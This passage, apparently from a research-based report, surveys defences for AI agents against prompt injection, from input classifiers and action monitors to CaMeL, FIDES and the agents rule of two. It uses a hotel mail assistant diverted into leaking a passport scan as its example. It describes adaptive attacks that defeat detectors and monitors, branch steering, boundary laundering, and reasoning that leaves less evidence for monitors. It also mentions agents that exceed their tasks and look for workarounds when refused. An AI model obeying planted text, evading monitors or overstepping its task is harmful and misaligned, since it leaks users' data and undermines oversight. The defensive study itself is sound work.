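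With both methods, the attacker's message reaches the hotel's assistant between markers, followed by a reminder to summarise the mail. A crude attack may well fail. But markers, like role tags, only give the model evidence of where text comes from, and the reminder helps little if the planted text presents sending the scan as necessary for preparing the summary.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre includes marking among the techniques that can make injection harder. Marking takes almost no effort to add and blocks no legitimate mail, so operators have little reason to leave it out, provided they don't rely on it.

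### Classifiers that scan incoming content

Before the agent's model acts on a tool result, a classifier estimates how likely the result is to contain an injection. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program withholds the text or warns the user. Many classifiers are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks.

The simplest scanners look for suspicious phrases. David C advises caution about these because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers recognise more variations, but they are smaller and less capable than the agent's model. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle or role-play that the agent's model can work out but the classifier can't. A classifier as capable as the agent's model would avoid this, but it would make every request slower and more expensive.

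Classifiers also raise false alarms. Suppose a tour operator emails the hotel, asking it to forward an attached passenger list to the night desk and delete last week's version. The message is genuine, but like the attacker's, it gives instructions and asks for personal data to be sent elsewhere. It is legitimate because of who sent it and why, which the classifier may be unable to tell from the text. If the program withholds the message, the summary will omit it, and the night desk may have no list when the coach arrives.

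Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance because attacks are rare. Suppose the hotel receives 6,000 messages a month, one of them an attack, and the classifier catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless messages. It will raise about 60 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its alerts will be real. Staff who see mostly false alarms will soon stop reading the alerts. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

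### Monitors that check proposed actions

A monitor compares each tool call the model proposes with the user's request before the program carries it out. The receptionist asked for a summary, which doesn't require sending a passport scan to a stranger, so the monitor blocks the call. Even if the attacker's message looks innocent, the theft still requires an action that the monitor can check.

The tour operator's message causes no trouble in this session because the assistant only has to summarise it. If the receptionist had asked the assistant to deal with the unread mail, forwarding the passenger list would be part of the job. The monitor would then have to decide whether the assistant should obey this email, a decision that is difficult for the model itself. OpenAI advises users of its browser agent against such broad requests. A narrow request also gives a monitor a definite task to compare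 an action with.

A monitor that checks only the type of call will miss altered details, such as an extra recipient. Even a more thorough monitor can't do much about a false total in a summary or the page visits in the Memory Heist, because neither involves an action that looks suspicious.

The designer must also decide what the monitor may read. A monitor that reads the incoming mail can judge an action in context, but the attacker's text can mislead it too. A monitor that sees only the user's request and the proposed tool call is harder to mislead but will misjudge more legitimate actions.

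Companies often combine these defences. Anthropic's auto mode, the setting behind the zeros in its browser test, pairs a scanner (its probes) with a monitor. If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply:

chance of a successful attack = P(model obeys) × P(scanner misses) × P(monitor misses)

If three layers of defense independently miss 4%, 10% and 10% of attacks, for example, one attack in 2,500 would succeed. But an attacker who knows about the layers can look for text that gets past all of them, and then the failures are no longer independent.

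Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how effective this combination can be. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on the model alone and 0.08% with auto mode. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with probes as the only safeguard, the rate fell much less, from 7.1% to 5.1%. The attacker in this test had optimised its attacks on the test cases. For the browser test, Anthropic mentions attackers refining their attacks against the model but does not mention them doing so against auto mode, so the larger reduction may not hold against someone who practises on the complete product.

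OpenAI now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's external sessions that use tools. The monitoring mainly targets the model's own misbehaviour, though it might also catch some diversions. Astra's system card also reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which leaves less evidence for a monitor that reads the reasoning.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

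*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defences, most of which were originally published with attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the defences relied on prompt design, three on training, four on detectors and two on information that the attacker supposedly lacked. Ten of the twelve dealt with prompt injection, and the other two were meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden answers.

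The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using four methods:

- **Gradients** use the model's internal calculations to find changes in wording that help the attack. This was the least reliable method.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures.
- **Search** has a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts so far.
- **Human red-teaming** took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

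The search method produced these results on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
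| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% |

The last column shows how often the search found a working attack within 800 tries, so it isn't comparable with success rates for single attempts. Successful searches took a median of 13 tries against the undefended model and 46 against PIGuard, but PIGuard also cut the share of tasks the agent completed almost in half. The researchers doubt that detectors would resist attacks even this well if they raised few enough false alarms to be practical.

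Two of the defences, MELON and Data Sentinel, rely on hidden information. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the data and not from the user. The search for attacks found text that took effect only in the first run. Data Sentinel gives a test model the incoming text and a secret word to repeat, and treats a failure to repeat the word as a sign of injection. The attacker learned to write text that passed this test but still changed the real task.

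Training on fixed attacks worked no better. AgentDojo's standard attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but the search succeeded in 96% of cases. GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model. It resisted every fixed attack without an added defence, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of cases, or 47% with spotlighting.

People did better than the search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. But hundreds of people tried, and the search had only one run at each scenario. The best individual who attempted all 29 reached 75%.

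The attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. For example, the search received the detectors' confidence scores, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning. The study also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which Alizadeh and colleagues used to test leaks of personal data. Still, fixed attacks had a 0% success rate against MELON and PIGuard, while the study's own attacks succeeded in most cases, so a low success rate for fixed attacks is almost no evidence that a defense is secure.

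The study didn't test training in which the attacks improve along with the model. According to its discussion, only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness in image recognition, and only against the kinds of attack used in the training. Two of the researchers, Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao, later worked on IH-Challenge, and GPT-Red took the idea further. GPT-Red did far better than people against GPT-5.1, which qualifies the study's finding about human attackers. Anthropic cites the study to support its own warning about fixed tests.

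### Can the model itself be made safe?

In December 2025, David C concluded from a comparison with SQL injection that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". He advised buyers to be wary of products that claim to stop it, and suggested that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and comparing it to scams and social engineering, which persist because criminals adapt.

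The 2026 results prompted more optimism. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Boris Cherny of Anthropic was more careful, calling the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Models have improved. In OpenAI's older test of attacks through connectors, GPT-5.1 resisted about 65% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them.

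The evidence that prompt injection has been solved in browsers is weaker than the headline suggests. The Decoder itself notes that the zero failure rate depends on auto mode. Without it, Opus 5 failed in 3.7% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, failed in only 0.93%. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the complete product than about the model.

A model without a built-in boundary between instructions and data could still learn a very reliable one, and the argument by Pant and colleagues doesn't rule that out. OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams is only a prediction about attackers, and GPT-6 Astra is some evidence that defenders can improve faster than expected.

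The two sides are partly answering different questions. David C wants a guarantee, which no series of tests can provide. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about their own method, since failing to break a defence doesn't prove it secure. The optimists are asking whether successful attacks have become rare, and in tests on some surfaces they have. The two sides still disagree about how well those low rates would hold up against attackers who can practise on the finished product with its safeguards switched on. Anthropic has run public bounties in which outsiders attack its latest model directly, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card.

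## Separating the plan from untrusted data

Other defences are designed on the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool a model, and they use ordinary code to limit what happens next. They can give the kind of guarantee David C wants, because a rule in code works the same way however persuasive the attacker's text is. But the guarantee covers only certain harms, and an agent under such rules usually completes fewer of its tasks.

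### One model with tools, another in quarantine

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries data between them, using variable names to refer to the stored text.

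When the receptionist asks for a summary of the unread mail, the following happens.

1. The privileged model calls the mail tool. The controller fetches the messages, stores them as MAIL, and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of MAIL. The controller gives the messages to the quarantined model and stores its answer as SUMMARY.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display SUMMARY to the receptionist.

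The attacker's message may well fool the quarantined model, but that model can't search for a passport scan or send one. The privileged model could do both, but it never reads the message. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only chooses from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would defeat the protection. The design also trusts everything the user types, so a guest's message that the receptionist pastes into the chat window goes straight to the privileged model.

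Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. The two-model pattern protects the control flow (which tools the agent calls, and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that go into those calls). Suppose the receptionist asks the assistant to send Eva Novak her booking confirmation at the address given in her latest email. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has written to the hotel under Eva's name and given a different address, the assistant can end up sending the confirmation to the attacker. This is the altered task described earlier, in which the agent takes the expected steps with the wrong details.

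### CaMeL: the plan as a program

DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced a system called CaMeL to protect both. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how it works. For Eva's confirmation, the steps would be as follows.

**Writing the plan.** The privileged model turns the receptionist's request into a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It does this before any model has read the email:

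```
mail    = latest_email("Eva Novak")
address = quarantined_model("Find the reply address", mail)
file    = find_file("booking confirmation, Eva Novak")
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer. Nothing in the email can add a line to the program.

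**Labelling the values.** The interpreter labels every value. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, and they record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The interpreter computed the address from an email, so the address carries the email's label.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. A policy for sending mail might require a trusted recipient. This address came from an email, so the interpreter stops the call and can ask the receptionist to approve it.

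The design also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model sees only the receptionist's request. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it can be smaller. It may even be small enough to run on the hotel's own computer, so that the guests' mail would never have to leave the building.

### Labels and the rule for using them

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, applies the same idea to an agent that decides on one step at a time. It uses information-flow control, a technique computer scientists have used since the 1970s, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and has ordinary code enforce where data with each label may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for FIDES's labels.

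In FIDES, each value has an origin, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a set of readers, the people who may see it. When the agent produces a value z from two others, x and y, the program works out the new labels:

origin(z) = trusted only if origin(x) and origin(y) are both trusted

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both. The program can't determine which parts of a model's input the model used, so by default it treats all of them as used.

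The rule for a tool call then has two conditions:

call allowed ⇔ origin(v) is good enough for every v that the policy checks, and recipients ⊆ readers(data sent)

Here v can be either an argument, such as the recipient's address, or the decision to make the call. The decision takes its label from whatever the model had read by that point. For a call that sends nothing, such as one that deletes a file, only the condition on origins applies.

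An operator can choose how strictly to apply these two conditions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Microsoft, lets a tool send data if either the instruction came from a trusted source or the recipient is allowed to read the data. If the receptionist tells the assistant to send a passport scan to the police, the call goes through because the instruction came from a trusted source, even though the police are not among the scan's permitted readers. A stricter rule that required both conditions would block the call.

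CaMeL fixes the whole plan before the agent reads anything. FIDES is more flexible because its privileged model receives the results of earlier steps, except for values that would make its context window untrusted. The program hides those values in variables. The model can open a variable if necessary, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the program blocks any later call that requires a trusted decision.

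### The passport scan, with labels

Suppose the receptionist asks a FIDES-style assistant to deal with the unread mail. The assistant can't do this without reading the messages, so it opens them. Following Costa and colleagues' tests, the program takes the sender and recipients of each email as its readers:

| Value | Origin | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist's request | trusted | anyone |
| Attacker's message | untrusted | attacker, front desk |
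| Tour operator's message and passenger list | untrusted | tour operator, front desk |
| Guest's email with passport scan | untrusted | guest, front desk |

The planted text diverts the model, which searches the mailbox and fetches the scan. The program allows the search because it changes nothing and sends nothing out of the hotel. The model then proposes to send the scan to the attacker. This decision is untrusted because the model made it after reading outside mail, and the attacker is not one of the scan's two permitted readers. The program therefore refuses the call, and the scan stays in the hotel.

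The next message, from the tour operator, asks the hotel to forward the passenger list to the night desk and delete last week's version. When the assistant proposes to forward the list, the program blocks the call, as it did with the theft, because the decision is untrusted and the night desk was not among the email's recipients. The labels don't show which sender is a business partner and which is a thief.

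The hotel can partly fix this by counting all its staff as permitted readers of any mail the front desk receives. The looser policy then allows the call, because the night desk may see the list, but the stricter policy still blocks it. An attacker could now get the assistant to forward guests' mail to the night desk, which would be a nuisance but not a leak to an outsider. Both policies still block deleting last week's list, because an untrusted message prompted it, so someone has to approve the deletion or do it by hand.

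CaMeL would have stopped the theft earlier if the receptionist had asked only for a summary, because the program for that task contains no line that sends anything. It could hardly write a program for a request to deal with the mail, because it would have to write the program before knowing what actions the messages call for.

### AgentArmor: reconstructing the flow from the trace

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to build the agent around them. AgentArmor, from the Chinese company ByteDance, leaves the ordinary agent loop in place and analyses its trace, the record of what the agent has read and done. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps that the software repeats before each tool call.

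First, it turns the trace into a graph, with arrows from each piece of text to the calls and arguments it influenced. Then it adds information about the tools, including effects that the trace doesn't show, such as files that a command creates. Finally, it spreads labels for confidentiality and integrity along the arrows and checks that confidential data doesn't flow to a less confidential place and that unreliable data doesn't influence a call that requires reliable data.

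In the hotel example, an arrow should run from the attacker's message to the call that sends the passport scan, and AgentArmor would block the call. But the trace doesn't record why the model made a call, so another language model has to infer the arrows. If it wrongly attributes the call to the receptionist's request, the arrow from the attacker's message is missing and the call may pass the check. The check is ordinary code, but it relies on arrows inferred by a model that has read the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for attacks.

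### The cost in completed tasks

All three systems were tested on AgentDojo, the set of tests in which older models often leaked customers' details. The figures for FIDES are from Costa and colleagues, who used GPT-4o, and the percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four settings. The other rows are from Wang and colleagues, who also ran CaMeL for comparison.

| System | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
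|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 152 attacks | none | 84% | 50% |
| CaMeL | 41% | 0% | 73% | 48% |
| AgentArmor | 41% | 3% | 73% | 72% |

A result of zero successful attacks means more here than it did for detectors, because the rules in FIDES and CaMeL don't depend on wording. But the zero for FIDES depends on how success is defined. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks, which Costa and colleagues examined by hand and excluded. They attribute such discrepancies to scoring errors, actions that the policy allows, and attacks that only alter text.

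AgentArmor has the best balance in the table, but its 3% attack success rate was measured on fixed attacks and could rise against an attacker who adapts to the model that draws the arrows. It also caught only 40% of one simple type of attack on GPT-4o, in which the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a text and the attacker had added their own instructions to it.

The 48% for CaMeL comes from the makers of a competing system, and CaMeL's score depends heavily on how testers set it up. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL needs tool descriptions that state the exact format of each tool's output, because the privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. AgentDojo's standard descriptions leave this out. They also tested CaMeL with newer models on a different benchmark, in which several agents share industrial maintenance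 work. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The restrictions seem to hinder better models less, but the drop was still substantial.

Much of the loss in the FIDES test came from tasks that the policy was bound to block. In the banking tests, completion fell from 98.8% to 52.5%, partly because many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. GPT-4o also made mistakes with variables, such as confusing their names. FIDES did considerably better with o1, a stronger model at the time.

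Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual comparison. An undefended agent that may pay bills and send mail without asking is not a realistic alternative, they argue, because cautious products ask the user to approve such actions. They therefore counted how many tasks an agent could complete without any approval. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the privileged model about the labels and policies, so that it can plan around them. These are the results with GPT-5:

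| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed for all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every risky action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed as many tasks without asking for approval as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. Labels can therefore make an agent more useful to an operator who would otherwise require approvals. An operator who would have let the agent act freely loses no tasks with GPT-5 but may lose some with a weaker model. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.4% of tasks without approvals, compared with 70.1% for the ordinary agent with unlimited approvals. PRUDENTIA is also more expensive to run, at about four to six cents per task in a test with GPT-4o, or four to ten times the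 cost of a simple agent with labels.

PRUDENTIA reduces the number of approvals partly by asking the user to endorse a document once instead of approving every action based on it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But endorsement labels the whole text as trusted. If the email also contains an instruction in white letters on a white background, the receptionist could endorse it without seeing it. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that people judge correctly, and leave the design of safer approval screens to later work.

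### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the agent can't know which steps to take until it has read something. By their count, such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but over 40% of those in banking and in the workplace chat program Slack. Dealing with unread mail is a data-dependent task, and it is also the kind of task people most want an assistant to do.

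One way to handle these tasks is to show the privileged model only a very short answer from the quarantined model. Suppose the receptionist asks the assistant to check whether any message requests a meeting and, if so, to put it in the calendar. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and time into a variable, and the program creates the entry without showing them to the privileged model. An attacker can still cause a false calendar entry, but a yes or no conveys one bit, which is too little to contain a new instruction. A choice from a short list conveys only a little more, so the operator can decide how much influence to allow.

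A plan can also include branches for every situation the agent might meet. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model never sees the screen, so its plan has to cover everything from cookie banners to failed clicks. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan went unused in any one run. The best versions kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks, which is impressive for an agent that plans without seeing the screen but too low for most products.

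With so many branches, an attacker can get the agent to choose a harmful one that is already in the plan, without adding a step. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included closing any cookie banner, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Labels help little here because the same click can close a banner, delete a file or submit a form, depending on what is on the screen.

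*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a system that sets which tools each branch of a plan may use and which destinations it may visit. For example, the branch that closes a cookie banner would not be allowed to open an unknown site. If the task depends on a critical value that no authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it before the plan starts.

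### Harm that breaks no rule

Labels control where data may go but don't verify that the data are true. If an attacker uses a message to make the quarantined model omit a complaint from the summary or misstate an invoice total, the receptionist gets a false summary and the program doesn't block it. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the summary to be trusted, but it would then block every summary of outside mail.

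Displaying an answer can also leak data. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, though they note that an operator can check them as well. If the chat window loads images, the route used in EchoLeak stays open. A quarantined model that reads all the unread mail at once could put a guest's details into an image address in its summary, and the privileged model would pass the summary on without seeing it. The operator therefore has to treat the display as a way of sending data, or remove links and images from it. Willison's original proposal ruled out links and images to unapproved sites.

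An agent's choice of action can reveal private information even if the agent never sends the data itself. Suppose the plan is to check whether a guest's notes mention diabetes and, if so, to email a local clinic for its opening hours. The email contains nothing about the guest, but someone at the clinic who knows what prompts it can infer that a guest has the condition. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data but not this kind of inference, or leaks through side channels such as the timing of requests or the size of their packets. The Memory Heist showed that a series of small choices can spell out a name.

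A stronger property, noninterference, would require that nothing an outsider observes depends on the secret data. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, since an agent that had read anything private could then hardly use a tool whose effects outsiders can see. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests a standard between the two. It compares the agent with a reference agent that carries out a plan fixed before any untrusted text arrives. Take two possible values of the user's data, d and d′. The agent is secure if

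an injection lets the attacker tell d from d′ ⇒ the attacker could already tell them apart with the reference agent

By this standard, the email to the clinic is a security failure if planted text caused it, but not if the receptionist's request called for it, because the same leak would then occur without an attack. This distinction helps in judging a defence because it separates the leaks an injection adds from those the task causes anyway, though the guest might reasonably object to both.

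### Labels that get lost between agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, one of which takes the user's request and passes parts of it to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system can remain vulnerable as a whole even when CaMeL protects every agent in it. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which handled messages.

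The first two agents treated the planted text as untrusted data and stuck to their plans. But the third agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the whole text as trusted. It added a line to its program and sent the applicants' data to the attacker as well as to Julie. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, if any tool returns untrusted data, every such system with more than one agent has some request for which an attacker's text can reach an agent's plan.

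Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions, and the data keeps its labels as it moves. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial benchmark, performance was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than with ordinary CaMeL. These tests used no data-flow policies, so they show that multi-CaMeL protects the plan, but not that it stops every data leak.

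An assistant's memory can lose labels in much the same way. If the program saves a note from Monday's mail without its label and loads it on Thursday as the hotel's own preference, it then treats the attacker's text as trusted. A system that uses labels has to store them with every note.

### Who writes the policies

The guarantees hold only if someone supplies correct labels and policies, and most data arrive without labels. Costa and colleagues could infer an email's readers from its header, though they note that the sender may have shared the contents more widely. A passport scan in a shared folder has no header, so the hotel would have to choose a default set of readers. A default of "anyone" would let the assistant send the scan to a stranger. Operators could also let a classifier decide which documents to trust, but the guarantees would then depend on a detector again.

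Researchers disagree about how much work the policies require. Kolluri and colleagues consider two general policies enough in most practical cases, one for risky actions and one for sending data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* says instead that someone has to write the flow policy for each task. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES depend on a specification that these systems take as given. A general policy takes little time to write, but one stopped the night desk from getting its passenger list. A policy for that particular task could have let the list through, but someone would have had to write it before the coach arrived.

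CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, can use a language model to translate plain-language rules into formal logic, for example that the agent must never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient. It then checks CaMeL's program against the rules before the program runs. If some path through the program would break a rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model that path and asks for a better plan. If a rule were mistranslated, though, CaMeLoT would still enforce the incorrect version.

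Willison regards CaMeL as the first credible defence against prompt injection, but he is "deeply nervous" about ordinary users writing policies. After two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. The DeepMind researchers also list the work of writing and maintaining policies among CaMeL's limitations, along with the risk that users who see too many approval requests will accept them all.

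Separating the plan from untrusted data is easier when the agent has a narrow job. ConductorOne, a company that manages employees' access to software, has built agents that approve or deny access requests. The company's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes extending Willison's two-model pattern to several agents with different levels of clearance. An access request has only a few possible outcomes, so the developers can decide in advance what each agent may do. That is harder for the hotel's assistant, which has to handle whatever mail arrives.

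## Limiting what each session can read and send

The hotel's assistant has to handle whatever mail arrives, but the operator can limit each session to the messages, tools and internet access that its task requires. Planted text may still divert the assistant, but the assistant can then read less data and has fewer ways to send it out.

### The rule of two

The best-known rule for limiting an agent's powers comes from web browsers. *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, limits developers to combining two of three things: untrustworthy input, a programming language that permits memory errors, and high privilege. With all three, a single image-decoding bug could let a stranger take over the user's computer with a picture. Chrome's security team generally rejects such a feature until the developer removes one of the three, for example by running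 the code in a process with few permissions. The AEPD dates the rule to 2021 and Willison dates it to 2019. The earlier date fits the guideline's bug statistics, which are from March 2019.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the idea to agents. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these powers:

- reading untrusted input
- reaching sensitive systems or private data
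- changing something or communicating with the outside

If a task needs all three powers, a person must approve the agent's actions, or they must pass another reliable check. The rule is stricter than the lethal trifecta, which inspired it, because the third power includes changes that send nothing out, such as deleting a booking.

The limit applies to each session because a new session starts with a fresh context window that doesn't contain the planted text. An agent can also give up one capability and gain another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens internal files. Planted text may still be in its context window, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

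### Three versions of the mail assistant

The AEPD explains the rule with an agent that answers email automatically. If the agent reads mail from anyone, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and acts on its own, the operator should not allow it. The hotel's assistant is such an agent. The agency accepts three reduced versions, and each costs the receptionist something:

| Powers the assistant keeps | What the hotel changes | What the receptionist loses |
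|---|---|---|
| Untrusted mail and private data | A person approves every message and every other change | Automatic replies and filing |
| Private data and actions | The assistant reads only mail from verified, trusted senders | Help with mail from new guests |
| Untrusted mail and actions | The assistant has no access to guests' data | Any answer that depends on a booking |

The first version suits a front desk best, since the receptionist can still get summaries and drafts. But the AEPD counts changes to the agent's long-term memory as actions, so this assistant is also not allowed to save notes there without supervision.

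In the second version, a trusted colleague could forward a stranger's message containing the planted text, so the hotel would have to check who wrote each part of a message, not just who sent it.

The third version could answer questions about parking or breakfast. It is harder to build than it looks, because mail from strangers also contains private data. If the assistant reads all the unread mail in one session, the attacker's message and a guest's passport scan end up in the same context window. The hotel could start a new session for each message to keep the attacker's message separate from other people's mail, but the assistant could then no longer connect two messages about the same booking.

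Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected to Meta's diagram labeling this third combination "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. For example, the hotel's assistant could confirm free rooms for anyone who planted the right text. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences and as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its job.

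The AEPD adds that the rule is a minimum and deals only with cybersecurity. An agent that follows it may still work from outdated records, read more personal data than it needs, or handle data about children without the extra limits that apply. The rule would allow the birthday offer described earlier, because the assistant read the guests' passport scans but no text from a stranger.

### Access for one task

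An agent's job changes with every request, so least privilege requires the operator to grant access by request too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a way to do this. For a summary of the unread mail, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The receptionist's request creates a task token, a record tied to the person who asked and the running agent, which can also state what the task permits.
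2. The program exchanges the token for a credential that works for one resource and one kind of action, here reading the unread messages. The credential expires after a short time.
3. The mail server checks the credential at every call. If planted text makes the assistant search for a three-year-old passport scan, the server refuses.

The program keeps the credentials outside the context window, so the model can't reveal them. Giving credentials a short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen one and keeps a diverted agent from returning to the mailbox the next day. It offers little protection during the session, since a theft may take only two steps. If something goes wrong, the operator has to both stop the task and revoke the credential, because a credential may remain valid elsewhere after the task stops, and revoking it doesn't stop work already under way.

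Permission to use a tool does not limit an agent to the task it was given. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay that vendor that amount, but renewing the subscription means entering a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions, and that tended to look for another way when refused.

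A person or a program has to translate the user's request into a list of permitted data and actions. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, call this the semantic boundary problem. They want the user's task to set the boundary because companies tend to define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". The boundary is clear when the user asks for a summary of unread mail, but not when the user asks the assistant to deal with that mail, because what the assistant needs then depends on the contents of the messages. When a task needs to go beyond its original limits, OpenAI advises pausing for a new decision or approval instead of quietly widening access.

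The boundary must also apply when an agent delegates work to other agents. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book a trip, and the user's name and dates end up with a travel agent's software, a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user knows only the first agent in this chain. The researchers therefore built prototypes that attach the user's preferences to the protocols agents use to exchange data.

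No existing system seems to do all of this well. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals that let individual users set permissions. None fully met all three of their criteria: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The people the ICO consulted also disagreed about how much access to give an agent at the start. Some would widen access gradually as the agent proves reliable, while others want to provide more context from the beginning because it makes agents more useful.

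### Separate memories

Limiting the assistant's access to the mailbox protects less data if its memory contains copies of what it read there. The AEPD describes a customer service agent that stores personal details from every case in one shared memory. A customer could use prompt injection to extract information about other customers, or about the employees who use the agent.

Keeping a separate memory for each customer and kind of work would reduce this risk. The hotel's program would store notes from mail summaries apart from notes about accounting, and load only the store that fits the session. The false note an attacker planted on Monday would then not be loaded in Thursday's session with the accountant. It would remain in the mail store, though, and still affect later mail summaries. Separation is also less convenient, because a guest's preference recorded in one store may be unavailable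 in sessions that load another.

The AEPD also recommends strict retention periods and, where appropriate, switching off stored memory. For example, an assistant that summarises mail each morning has little need for stored data about last year's guests.

### Releasing only the fields a task needs

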